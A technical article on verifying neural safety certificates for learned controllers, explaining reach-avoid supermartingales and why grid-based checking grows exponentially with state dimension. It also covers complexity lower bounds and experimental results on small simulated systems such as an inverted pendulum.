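# Verifying neural safety certificates for learned controllers: why exhaustive checking scales poorly, and the alternatives

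## Safety certificates for learned controllers and what must be checked

A controller is the part of an automated system that picks an action based on the current state. For example, it might set a motor's torque based on the angle and speed of the arm the motor drives. Engineers increasingly train controllers by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tests a neural network's actions, usually in simulation, and adjusts the network until its average reward is high. That average is a poor measure of how the controller behaves in rare states, which in a car or a medical device may be the ones that cause harm.

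A certificate is a function, separate from the controller and often itself a neural network, that assigns a number to every state of the system. If these numbers satisfy a short list of conditions, a theorem guarantees that the system avoids danger, reaches its goal, or both. *Neural Control with Certificates for Safe Autonomy* (Zikelic, 2025) calls a certificate a "locally checkable witness of correctness". Each condition concerns a single state and the step that follows it, so checking the conditions doesn't require tracing whole runs of the system, which may never end. Checking them is still difficult because they must hold at every state, and a continuous system has infinitely many states.

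### The closed loop, and a pendulum

A controller acts on a physical system, the system moves to a new state, and the controller reads that state and acts again. In discrete time this closed-loop system obeys

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), ω(t)),

where x(t) is the state at step t, π is the controller (much of the literature calls it the policy), ω(t) is a random disturbance, and f describes the physics.

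An inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep balanced above its pivot, is a convenient example because its state has only two variables, the angle from upright and the angular velocity. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which gravity pulls the rod over harder the more it leans, the motor has limited strength, and noise shifts the angle by up to 0.01 radians at each step. Both variables range from −0.7 to 0.7 (for the angle, about 40 degrees to either side). The pendulum starts with both between −0.3 and 0.3, and the target is to bring both between −0.2 and 0.2. A state is unsafe if the rod leans by 0.6 radians or more and is not swinging back.

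The controller has a reach-avoid task, meaning it must reach the target without first entering the unsafe set. Since noise can always cause a failure, the controller is required to succeed with probability at least p, say 99%, from every initial state.

### Barrier certificates

Suppose for a moment that there is no noise. One could simulate the pendulum from many starting points, but never from all of them. In 2004 Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed a proof that needs no simulation. It rests on a function B of the state, the barrier certificate, which in discrete time must satisfy three conditions:

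1. B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
2. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ B(x) at every state, so that no step raises the value.

These conditions guarantee safety because B starts at or below zero on every run and never increases, so the run can't reach an unsafe state, where B is above zero. The method is named after the barrier formed by the surface where B equals zero. Prajna and Jadbabaie worked in continuous time, where the third condition concerns the rate of change of B along the motion instead of its change over a step.

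*On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Rantzer, 2005) illustrates the conditions with a four-state system. State 1 is the initial state and state 4 is unsafe. The system can move from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 2 to 4. The third condition requires B(4) ≤ B(2) ≤ B(1), so B(4) cannot be positive while B(1) is zero or less. No certificate exists, which is correct because the system can reach the unsafe state by moving from 1 to 2 to 4. If theransition between 2 and 4 is reversed, a certificate exists, with B equal to 0 at states 1, 2 and 3 and 1 at state 4. Prajna and Rantzer also proved that, under a technical condition on the dynamics, every safe continuous system without noise has a barrier certificate, but finding and checking one remain practical obstacles.

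Barrier certificates are related to an older tool, the Lyapunov function, which control engineers use to prove that a system is stable. A Lyapunov function behaves like an energy that decreases along every motion until the system settles, whereas a barrier certificate proves that the system stays out of certain states. For decades people designed such functions by hand. For systems with polynomial equations, Prajna and Jadbabaie automated the search using sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. They noted that the computation grows only polynomially with the number of state variables if the degrees stay fixed. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, whose group developed much of the later work, nonetheless judge in their 2023 survey, *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic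 Systems*, that the method scales badly with dimension. It also does not directly cover a pendulum whose equations contain a sine and whose motor is controlled by a neural network. These limits are a large part of the case for making the certificate a neural network too.

A barrier certificate proves that an existing controller is safe, whereas a control barrier function helps to choose the controller's actions. At every state, at least one available action must keep the function's value from moving towards the unsafe side too fast. Software can then restrict the controller to such actions. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) presents this kind of safety as the "dual" of stability, with control barrier functions playing the role that control Lyapunov functions play for stability.

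### What changes when there is noise

With noise, the third barrier condition is usually too strict. A disturbance can push the pendulum outward just as the motor pulls it back, so there may be no function that decreases under every possible disturbance. A function can still decrease on average over the disturbances.

Safety certificates for stochastic systems rely on supermartingales, which are random processes whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never above the present value. A gambler's fortune in a casino is the usual example, since a single bet may win but no bet raises the expected fortune. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas extended barrier certificates to stochastic systems in *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004). Their certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching the unsafe set, whereas the earlier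 certificate proved that the system never reaches it.

A second line of work came from computer science. In *Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales*, Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan (2013) wanted to prove that programs that make random choices eventually stop. One of their examples is a race in which a tortoise starts 30 units ahead of a hare and moves 1 unit per round. The hare tosses a coin each round, and on heads it jumps a random distance between 0 and 10 units. The program stops once the hare is in front. It could run forever, because the coin could land tails every time. But the hare moves 2.5 units per round on average, so the gap shrinks by an average of 1.5 units per round, which is enough to prove that the race ends with probability 1. The hare can finish at most 9 units ahead, so the gap shrinks by 30 to 39 units in total, and the expected length of the race is between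 20 and 26 rounds.

A ranking supermartingale (RSM) certifies that a stochastic system reaches a target set. Žikelić traces the idea to work by Kushner in 1966, and by the time of Abate et al. (2021), automated search for RSMs was the typical way to mechanise termination proofs for probabilistic programs. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) applied RSMs to controllers. In that paper, an RSM is a continuous, nonnegative function V whose expected value falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 at each step from any state outside the target set. Such a function proves that the system reaches the target with probability 1, and within V(x(0))/ε steps on average, where x(0) is the initial state. It doesn't prove that the system avoids the unsafe set on the way.

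### The reach-avoid supermartingale

Žikelić and colleagues combined the two lines. Their reach-avoid supermartingale, or RASM, is a continuous function V from states to numbers with four properties:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state.
3. V(x) ≥ 1/(1−p) at every unsafe state.
4. For some fixed ε > 0, at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1−p), the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x) − ε.

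The fourth property allows some steps to increase the value. For example, from a state with value 10, the system might move to a state with value 5 with probability 0.9 and to one with value 50 with probability 0.1. The expected next value is 9.5, so the condition holds with ε = 0.5, even though one step in ten takes the system much closer to danger.

Let p = 0.99, so 1/(1−p) = 100. If the pendulum starts where V is at most 1, V must rise to at least 100 before the pendulum can be in an unsafe state. The proof follows V along a run and freezes it in two cases. If the pendulum reaches the target first, the proof holds the value at 0 from then on. If V reaches 100 first, the proof holds it at 100. Before freezing, the fourth property makes the expected value fall. Freezing never raises the value, and the value does not change afterwards. The frozen process is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale.

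Jean Ville proved a bound for such processes in 1939. The probability that the process ever reaches a level λ is at most its expected starting value divided by λ, and *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) gives an equivalent form. Markov's inequality gives the same bound for one fixed moment, but Ville's covers all moments at once, so it can support a safety claim without a time limit. For example, suppose a gambler enters a casino with 1 coin and resolves to leave on reaching 100. If that happens with probability q, the gambler's expected holdings are at least 100q. The games cannot raise the expected holdings above 1 coin, so q is at most 1/100. Statisticians use the same inequality when they want to watch data as they arrive and stop at any time, as *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds*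 (2025) describes.

For the pendulum, Ville's inequality implies that the chance that V ever reaches 100 is at most V(x(0))/100, which is no more than 1%. For an initial state with value 0.2, the bound is 0.2%.

So far the argument shows only that the pendulum probably avoids the unsafe set. It might still move forever without reaching either that set or the target, but the strict decrease by ε gives this probability 0. The value starts at 1 or less, falls by ε on average at each step before freezing, and cannot drop below 0, so the expected number of steps before it freezes is at most 1/ε. It therefore freezes with probability 1. It freezes at 100 in at most 1% of runs and at 0 in the rest, so in at least 99% of runs the pendulum reaches the target without touching the unsafe set.

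The older certificates are limiting cases of the RASM. A RASM becomes an RSM if the unsafe set is removed and p is set to 1, and a stochastic barrier function if the target is removed and ε is allowed to be 0. A RASM cannot guarantee with certainty that the system avoids an unsafe set, because the required value 1/(1−p) would be infinite at p = 1.

### Conventions differ between papers

From here on, a high value means danger and a low value means safety or progress, and initial states have values of at most 1. The original papers use other scales. Control barrier functions usually have the opposite sign, and Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan's ranking function decreases until it is negative. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) takes the logarithm of the RASM conditions, so for p = 0.99 the thresholds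 for initial and unsafe states are 0 and about 4.6 instead of 1 and 100.

| Certificate | Value at initial states | Value at unsafe states | Behaviour along the dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier certificate | at most 0 | above 0 | never rises |
| Control barrier function | at least 0 | below 0 | some action keeps it from falling too fast |
| Stochastic barrier function | at most 1 | at least 1/(1−p) | expected value does not rise below the unsafe level |
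| RSM | no condition | no condition | expected value falls by ε outside the target |
| RASM | at most 1 | at least 1/(1−p) | expected value falls by ε outside the target and below the unsafe level |
| Logarithmic RASM | at most 0 | at least log(1/(1−p)) | exponential of the certificate is a RASM |

*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends these certificates from discrete steps to continuous time. It certifies, again on a noisy inverted pendulum, that the system reaches one region, avoids others on the way, and then stays in the region it reached.

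### The learner-verifier loop

Žikelić and colleagues generate a reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM) for a neural controller automatically, by alternating between two programs. A learner trains a candidate, and a verifier tries to prove that the candidate meets the RASM conditions.

Training begins with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the controller for reaching target states and penalises it for unsafe ones. The learner then lays a grid over the state space and trains a second network as V. Both networks are small, with two hidden layers of 128 units each. The last operation in V outputs only positive numbers, so V satisfies the first RASM condition by construction. The learner turns each remaining condition into a penalty. For example, an initial grid point where V is 1.3 adds a penalty of 0.3, while one where V is 0.8 adds none. For the expected decrease condition, the learner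 samples random disturbances at each grid point, averages V over the resulting next states, and adds a penalty if that average is not far enough below the value of V at the grid point. Gradient descent reduces the sum of the penalties by adjusting V and, if the user allows it, the controller.

The verifier either accepts the learner's result or returns counterexamples, which are states where it could not establish a condition. The procedure adds these to the training set, refines the grid, and runs the learner again. The loop ends with a proof or a timeout, which Žikelić and colleagues set at three hours. The same procedure can check an existing controller if the controller is frozen, or repair one that falls short if the controller is free to change. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that each round is not guaranteed to improve on the last, because gradient descent on a neural network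 may not find the best solution even where one exists.

### Why a low training loss is not a proof

The verifier is still needed after training, even if the total penalty is zero at every grid point, because the certificate's conditions could fail between those points.

Suppose, however, that under the trained controller the motor's push balances gravity near an angle of 0.35, so the pendulum can hover there indefinitely. No valid RASM can cover this region, because a function that decreases by ε on average at every step would eventually fall below zero. The fourth condition must therefore fail somewhere near that angle. If the region lies between the training points, the penalty does not reflect the failure. The guarantee is still lost, because the proof relies on the condition holding at every state a run might visit, and a run that enters this region may never leave.

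The penalties are also inexact at the grid points themselves. The true expected value of V after one step is an average over all disturbances, and for a neural network this average generally has no formula. The learner estimates it from a few random draws, which can make the certificate look better than it is. Lechner and colleagues rejected sampling for the verifier because it gives only statistical bounds. Sampling error can also penalize a valid certificate. Žikelić and colleagues show that a certificate that has passed verification can still have a positive training loss, which goes to zero only as the number of draws grows without limit.

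The verifier has to replace both kinds of sampling with guaranteed bounds. For the disturbances, it divides the range of the noise into small cells, computes an upper bound on V over each cell, and weights each bound by the cell's probability. It computes these bounds with bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer and tracks the highest and lowest values that can come out. The same technique checks the conditions on initial and unsafe states, one grid cell at a time.

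The expected decrease between grid points requires a limit on how fast things can change. A Lipschitz constant supplies it: a function g has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between the points. Let τ be the mesh of the grid, so that every state lies within τ of a grid point. Between a state and its nearest grid point the controller's action changes by at most L_π·τ, the next state by at most L_f·(1 + L_π)·τ, and the value of V there by at most L_V times that. The present value of V changes by at most L_V·τ. Adding these up gives τ·K, with

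K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1).

If V falls in expectation by more than τ·K at a grid point, it must therefore fall at every nearby state, including in any small region the training points missed. Later work uses this scheme with small changes. Badings and colleagues use bound propagation for part of the margin, which makes the test slightly easier to pass. *VeRecycle* (2025) also combines Lipschitz constants with interval bounds over cells.

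The Lipschitz constants are large. In the pendulum task, initial and unsafe states lie as little as 0.3 apart, and for p = 0.99 the certificate's value must rise from 1 to 100 over that distance. L_V is therefore at least 99/0.3, or 330. The estimate used in verification is always higher, because computing the smallest Lipschitz constant of a neural network exactly is intractable, so verifiers use upper bounds.

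Žikelić and colleagues prove that their verifier is sound, meaning that any candidate that passes all these tests is a RASM, provided the verifier's assumptions hold, including that f and the distribution of the noise are known. If a candidate fails, the controller may be unsafe, the controller may be safe but the candidate for V poor, or the candidate may be valid but the grid too coarse to show it. A finer grid removes the last possibility, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

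## Why checking every state becomes exponentially expensive

A grid-based verifier accepts a certificate only if the certificate passes a test at every point of a grid over the state space. The grid is small for a system with two state variables, but with six variables and the same spacing it has hundreds of trillions of points. Designers could avoid some of this growth by building the verifier differently, but the rest is unavoidable for any verifier that works from the same information.

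### The grid check, written out

Write g(x) for the expected change in the certificate V over one step from state x:

g(x) = E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] − V(x).

The expected decrease condition requires g(x) ≤ −ε, but the verifier bounds g only at grid points. It accepts a grid point y if g(y) < −τ·K, where τ is the mesh and K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1).

Within distance τ of y, g can rise by at most τ·K, so if y passes, g is negative at all of those states. Lechner and colleagues measure distance in the 1-norm, the sum of the differences in all the variables. Their proof compares two nearby states under the same disturbance ω, so the limit on the change in V holds for every ω and therefore for the average over ω. Since the grid has finitely many points, the smallest margin by which any of them passes the test can serve as ε for the whole region.

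To bound the expectation in g, the verifier must also divide the noise into cells. If it cuts each of q noise variables into m intervals, it needs m^q evaluations per grid point. The intervals must be narrow because the bound uses the highest value of V in each cell, which makes it too pessimistic when the cells are wide.

Lechner and colleagues also cover noise with no finite range by assuming that the noise variables are independent and replacing each with its percentile, which lies between 0 and 1. To see how many cells a useful bound needs, they compared the bound at 100 random pendulum states with the average of V over 1,000 simulated next states. A modest number of cells gave a tight bound, so m can be small, but the number of evaluations is still exponential in q.

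### Counting the cells

The simplest grid divides the state space into small cubes and places a grid point at the centre of each. The corners of a cube are farthest from its centre, and with d variables their 1-norm distance is d times half the side. To keep this distance within the mesh τ, Badings and colleagues give each cell a half-width of τ/d. Lechner and colleagues used a mesh of 0.01 for the pendulum and needed 0.002 for another system with two variables. If every variable runs from 0 to 1, a mesh of 0.01 gives cells with side 0.02/d, so there are 50d cells along each axis and (50d)^d in all.

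| State variables | Cells | Time at a million checks per second | Time with 10 intervals for each of d noise variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds | 1 second |
| 3 | 3.4 million | 3.4 seconds | 56 minutes |
| 4 | 1.6 billion | 27 minutes | 185 days |
| 5 | 9.8 × 10^11 | 11 days | 3,100 years |
| 6 | 7.3 × 10^14 | 23 years | 23 million years |

The last column assumes that noise acts on every state variable and counts each noise cell as one check. Many systems have fewer noise variables than state variables, so their times fall between those in the two time columns.

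Faster hardware helps little. Going from five variables to six multiplies the number of cells by about 750, and going from six to seven by almost 900, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle roughly one more variable in the same time. A quadrotor drone needs about twelve variables for its position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate, which makes 2 × 10^33 cells at this mesh.

The choice of norm accounts for part of the growth. If the verifier measured distance by the largest difference in any one variable, each axis would need only 50 cells regardless of dimension, and six variables would need about 16 billion cells in total. But the Lipschitz constants would then have to use the same distance, and they can be up to d times as large. Larger constants require a finer mesh, which can cancel the reduction in cells.

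### What makes the mesh small

A mesh of 0.01 is sufficient only if V falls fast enough. Suppose V falls in expectation by an amount δ at the grid points. The test then requires a mesh below δ/K, and the unit cube needs more than

(d·K / 2δ)^d

cells. Doubling K multiplies the count by 4 with two variables and by 64 with six. Halving δ has the same effect.

δ is limited because V starts at 1 or less and can't go below 0. A step from an initial state can therefore lower V by at most 1. If the system needs about 20 steps to reach the target and V falls by a similar amount at each, δ is about 1/20. Simulating the same motion with shorter time steps makes δ even smaller.

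The demanded probability p pushes K up. Since V must rise from 1 to 1/(1−p) between the initial and the unsafe states,

L_V ≥ (1/(1−p) − 1) / D,

where D is the smallest distance between an initial and an unsafe state. Badings and colleagues point out that this limit holds for every reach-avoid supermartingale, however the learner obtained it. In the pendulum task D is 0.3. To see the effect on the grid, suppose that L_f and L_π are both 1, which makes K three times L_V, and let V fall by the full 1 at initial states outside the target. Over the pendulum's state space, which is 1.4 wide in both variables, a uniform grid then needs at least about

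- 16,000 cells for p = 0.9,
- 1.9 million for p = 0.99,
- 200 million for p = 0.999,
- 20 billion for p = 0.9999.

Each additional nine in the required probability p, such as going from 0.99 to 0.999, multiplies the number of states to check by about 100, and would multiply it by about a million with six variables. Logarithmic certificates weaken this dependence on p. For p = 0.99, they lower the smallest possible L_V from 330 to about 15.

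A uniform grid uses more points than necessary where V falls quickly. Badings and colleagues start with a coarse grid and subdivide only the cells that fail, by a factor that depends on how badly each one fails. If a grid point violates a condition outright, they stop refining and return to the learner, because a finer grid cannot fix the violation. Local refinement can save a lot of computation. But as long as the test uses one K for the whole state space, every cell among the initial states outside the target still needs a mesh below 1/K, so the number of those cells alone grows as K^d.

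### How loose Lipschitz bounds add to the cost

The usual upper bound on L_V is the product of one constant per layer of the network. Badings and colleagues show how loose this bound can be with a small example. Their network has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden ReLU units, each of which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The weighted sums are 4a − b for the first unit and b − a for the second. The network's output is the first unit's output plus twice the second's.

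Changing a by 1 changes the first sum by 4 and the second by 1, so the first layer's constant is 5. The second layer's constant is 2 because the second hidden unit counts double, so the product is 10. The product is calculated as if the whole change of 5 passed through the second unit, but most of it passes through the first. The output changes fastest where only the first unit is active, and its slope in a is 4 there. The smallest valid Lipschitz constant is therefore 4, which makes the product 2.5 times too large. Since K is proportional to L_V, this error multiplies the number of cells by about 6 with two variables and by about 244 with six.

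Badings and colleagues tighten the bound in two ways. They weight each hidden unit by its influence on the output, which lowers the bound in the example from 10 to 6. They also split each ReLU into half the identity function plus half the absolute value. The identity half is linear, so for that part they can multiply the layers' matrices before taking norms. Together, the two steps lower the bound to 4, the exact value.

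Solvers can rarely compute an exact answer for larger networks in reasonable time. On trained controllers and certificates, Badings and colleagues compared their method with LipBaB, a solver that keeps improving its bound as it runs. Their method took 0.2 seconds. LipBaB produced its first bound after 0.5 seconds, on average 40% larger than theirs, and usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better one. The networks change in every round of the learner-verifier loop, so the verifier would have to repeat this computation each time.

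Training can also keep the constants small. Žikelić and colleagues add a penalty to the learner's loss when the layer-by-layer bound for the controller or the certificate exceeds a threshold. This allows a wider mesh, which they find speeds up verification considerably. The penalty cannot reduce L_V below the limit set by p and D.

### A lower bound for any method that uses only values

So far we have shown the exponential cost for only one procedure, but a short argument shows that no choice of points avoids it for a verifier that uses only K and the values of g at the points it evaluates. Yurii Nesterov uses the same reasoning in his textbook on convex optimisation to show that minimising a Lipschitz function from its values takes exponentially many evaluations.

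Suppose that every evaluation returns −δ, and that some state z lies farther than δ/K from all the evaluated states. At least two functions with Lipschitz constant K fit these evaluations. One equals −δ everywhere. The other equals −δ except near z, where it rises with slope K to a peak above zero. A verifier that accepts the first function must also accept the second, which violates the decrease condition at z, so the verifier is unsound.

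A sound verifier must therefore evaluate some point within r = δ/K of every state before it accepts. Choosing each point based on earlier results doesn't help, because the results are all the same. In the 1-norm, the states within distance r of a point fill a volume of (2r)^d/d!, so covering the unit cube takes at least d!/(2r)^d points. For r = 0.01 and six variables, that is 1.1 × 10^13 points, which would take about 130 days to check at a million per second. The cubic grid uses about 65 times as many, so better placement could reduce the number by up to that factor, but it would still be exponential in d.

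This bound needs no unproved assumption, but it applies to the hardest functions with a given K. A certificate whose expected value falls steeply over most of the state space can need far fewer points. A real verifier can also use the weights of both networks, in addition to function values.

### What reading the weights can and cannot save

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each of them. An exact verifier can use linear programming to find the highest output on each region, without a mesh or Lipschitz constant, but there may be too many regions to check. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on their number that grows as n^(hd) for a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n units. For two hidden layers of 128 units, the size Žikelić and colleagues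 used, this is 128^4, or about 270 million, with two state variables and about 2 × 10^25 with six. The dimension is again in the exponent, though trained networks may have far fewer regions than the bound allows.

A verifier can use the weights without going through regions, but complexity theory gives evidence that no method is fast on all networks. Katz and co-workers showed in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input to a ReLU network violates a given condition. A proposed violation is easy to check, but a polynomial-time algorithm that found a violation whenever one existed could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

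Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a construction that makes the connection concrete. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Each logical variable becomes a network input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and each clause becomes four ReLUs:

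- Three of them, one per term, contribute 1/3 each if their term is true and 0 if it is false.
- The fourth subtracts the excess when more than one term is true: 1/3 for two true terms and 2/3 for three.

A satisfied clause therefore contributes exactly 1/3 to the output, and an unsatisfied one contributes 0. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so intermediate values give no advantage. If all inputs are 1/2, for instance, each clause contributes −1/6. With m clauses, the highest output is m/3 if some assignment satisfies them all, and at most (m−1)/3 otherwise. An exact verifier that can decide whether the output ever exceeds a threshold between those two numbers also solves the logic problem.

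Such networks look contrived, so Soltanalian examined whether their difficulty depends on exact weights by adding a small random error to each one. The proof uses a version of 3-SAT in which either all clauses are satisfiable or every assignment fails at least a tenth of them. Both the gap between these two cases and the combined effect of the errors grow in proportion to the number of clauses. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1/2048, their combined effect is too small to close the gap, and the verifier's correct answer stays the same with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). Therefore, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time, no exact verifier can be fast on average over the errors for every starting network. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

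Exact Lipschitz constants are also hard to compute. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing one is NP-hard for a ReLU network with a single hidden layer when distances between inputs are Euclidean. Froese and colleagues extended the result to other norms, including the 1-norm that grid verifiers use. They also found that the 1-norm constant can be computed in polynomial time if the network's architecture forces its output to be a convex function of its input. However, many certificates need shapes that are not convex.

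### Hardness in the number of state variables

NP-completeness leaves open how verification time grows when the dimension d is fixed. In Soltanalian's construction, the number of inputs grows with the logic problem, but an engineer with a six-variable system wants to know how verification time grows as the networks get larger. Suppose verification took 2^d·N^3 steps, where N is the size of the network's description. Six variables would then add only a factor of 64, so the exponential growth in d would hardly matter.

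A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in f(d)·N^c steps, where f can be any function but c does not depend on d. Froese and colleagues show that network verification probably has no such algorithm. They translate the clique problem, which is to find k nodes in a graph that are all linked to one another, into verifying a network with one hidden layer and a number of inputs proportional to k. A fixed-parameter algorithm for verification would therefore give one for the clique problem, contradicting the assumption FPT ≠ W[1], which plays a role for such problems similar to that of P ≠ NP for ordinary ones. If the assumption holds, the exponent of N in the running time must keep growing with the number of inputs d.

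Verification can be hard even in low dimensions. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive remains NP-hard with a single input variable if the number of layers can grow. The grid check also scales poorly with depth, because a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with the number of layers, which requires a correspondingly finer mesh.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

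FPT ≠ W[1] implies that the exponent of N grows with d, but it doesn't determine how fast. To bound the growth rate, Froese and colleagues relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. Under this hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of logical variables in the worst case. Froese and colleagues used it to show that verification takes at least n^(cd) steps for some constant c > 0 when the number of layers is fixed. If the hypothesis holds, checking the linear regions one by one is close to the best possible method.

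The hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in subexponential time, and Anthropic reported another the same month (*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026)). Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, a Czech news report, describes the computer check of OpenAI's proof in Lean. The check covers a slightly weaker time bound that still refutes the hypothesis. P versus NP remains open because the new algorithm takes more than polynomial time. Ryan Williams of MIT, a prominent sceptic of the hypothesis, told AFP he felt "vindicated" (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

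The n^(cd) lower bound for verification therefore no longer follows from a tenable hypothesis, though it may still be true. The weaker result from FPT ≠ W[1] stands, but it allows algorithms whose exponent grows much more slowly than d. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* recovers lower bounds for several other problems under the same assumption. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) instead uses the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. That hypothesis remains plausible but gives weaker bounds.

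In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020), Jordan and Dimakis also assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a rough estimate of the Lipschitz constant, even if the estimate may be off by a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. That assumption no longer holds, but Froese and colleagues list a version that needs only P ≠ NP. For networks with two hidden layers, approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

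Losing a lower bound also does not by itself produce a faster verifier. The new 3-SAT algorithm speeds up another problem only if that problem translates into a sufficiently small formula. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) could not get its speed-up for a graph problem directly from that algorithm, so it had to introduce a new way of transferring the running time. Exact verification of a ReLU network also translates into 3-SAT, as every problem in NP does, but the formula can be so much larger than the network that subexponential time in the formula's size saves no time.

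The grid counts follow from the geometry of the state space, and the lower bound for methods that use only values does not depend on the hypothesis, so the refutation changes neither.

### State-space explosion is a different problem

Engineers who verify digital circuits and software protocols also face exponential growth, which they call state-space explosion. In model checking, a program searches the states of a finite system for any reachable one that violates a requirement. A circuit with 20 on-off memory elements has 2^20 states, about a million, and each additional element doubles the number. The circuit may behave completely differently in two states that differ in only one element.

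The pendulum has infinitely many states, which the checking method divides into 10,000 cells. A smoother certificate or a tighter Lipschitz bound allows larger cells, so fewer are needed. The circuit, however, has a million states no matter how much is known about them. Model checkers can therefore save work by merging states or representing them together with a logical formula, while certificate verifiers can save work by reducing K or increasing δ.

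Both problems arise when engineers replace a continuous system with a finite model and check that instead. The model's states are cells of the continuous space, so their number grows exponentially with dimension. Žikelić and colleagues add that the approximation error accumulates at every step, so the model must be finer to cover a longer period. A certificate avoids this second problem because its conditions concern only a single step.

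### The premises behind the exponential count

The count of 7.3 × 10^14 cells for six variables depends on five assumptions, and each alternative to the grid check drops at least one of them.

1. The conditions must hold at every state. A runtime monitor looks only at the states that the system actually visits.
2. The verifier extends its results between grid points by Lipschitz constants alone. Bound propagation and constraint solvers also use the networks' weights, which can be much faster on particular networks even though the worst case remains hard.
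3. The system is one undivided block. If six variables separate into two groups of three, and each group can have its own certificate, the two grids together have fewer than 7 million cells.
4. The verdict must be certain. A sampling-based check accepts a small chance of error, and the number of random states it needs to estimate how often a condition fails does not depend on d.
5. All the checking takes place before deployment. Runtime assurance leaves part of the work until the system is running, when a trusted backup controller can take over from the learned one.

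## Experiments with grid-based verification of neural supermartingales

Researchers have run the grid check on simulated systems with two, three and, in one preliminary experiment, four state variables. The early runs took minutes to prove that a two-variable system reaches a target region. Later runs proved stronger properties and much higher probabilities, mainly because tighter bounds allowed coarser grids.

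### Reaching a target

Lechner and colleagues tested their verifier on an inverted pendulum and a linear system, each with two state variables. At each step, the linear system multiplies its state by a fixed matrix, then adds the effect of the controller's action and noise. The action must lie between −1 and 1. For each system, they trained a controller with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, then froze it and searched for a ranking supermartingale (RSM), which would prove that the system reaches the target region with probability 1. The controllers had two hidden layers of 128 units each, and the RSMs had one.

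The state space contained all states where the absolute values of the two variables add up to at most 0.5. In the target region they add up to at most 0.2. The loop found a valid RSM for both systems:

- The linear system took four rounds, a mesh of 0.002 and 559 seconds.
- The pendulum took two rounds, a mesh of 0.01 and 176 seconds.

These times cover the whole loop, on a machine with four processor cores and one consumer graphics card.

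If the cells are as wide as the mesh allows, the linear system's grid has about 105,000 points and the pendulum's has about 4,200. The linear system's grid has 25 times as many points, but its run took only about three times as long, and two extra rounds explain part of that increase. With two variables, most of the time is probably spent on work that barely depends on the grid, such as training. Runtimes at this size are therefore a poor guide to how fast checking time grows.

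An RSM also gives bounds on how long the system takes. If the certificate shows that the pendulum needs at most 100 steps on average from some starting state, then by Markov's inequality the chance that it needs 1,000 steps or more is at most 10%. For systems that can move only a limited distance per step, Lechner and colleagues derive a second bound on this chance, which falls exponentially with the number of steps.

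They identify the exponential growth of the grid as the factor that limits their method. They suggest remedying this with grids that are finer in some regions or along some axes than in others.

### Reaching a target while avoiding danger

Žikelić and colleagues used three tasks, again with two state variables each. Two were versions of the pendulum and the linear system with unsafe regions added. In the third, an agent starts near the left or right edge of a square and must reach the centre without hitting an obstacle at the top or the bottom. For each task they ran the loop with several values of the required probability p and reported the highest value it verified within three hours.

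For comparison, they also built a reach-avoid guarantee from an ordinary RSM. They trained the RSM without regard to the unsafe set, then rescaled it so that its minimum was 0 and its maximum over the initial states was 1. If its minimum over the unsafe states is then u, Ville's inequality gives a success probability of at least 1 − 1/u.

| Task | RSM, with safety considered afterwards | RASM |
|---|---|---|
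| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | failed | 90.4% |

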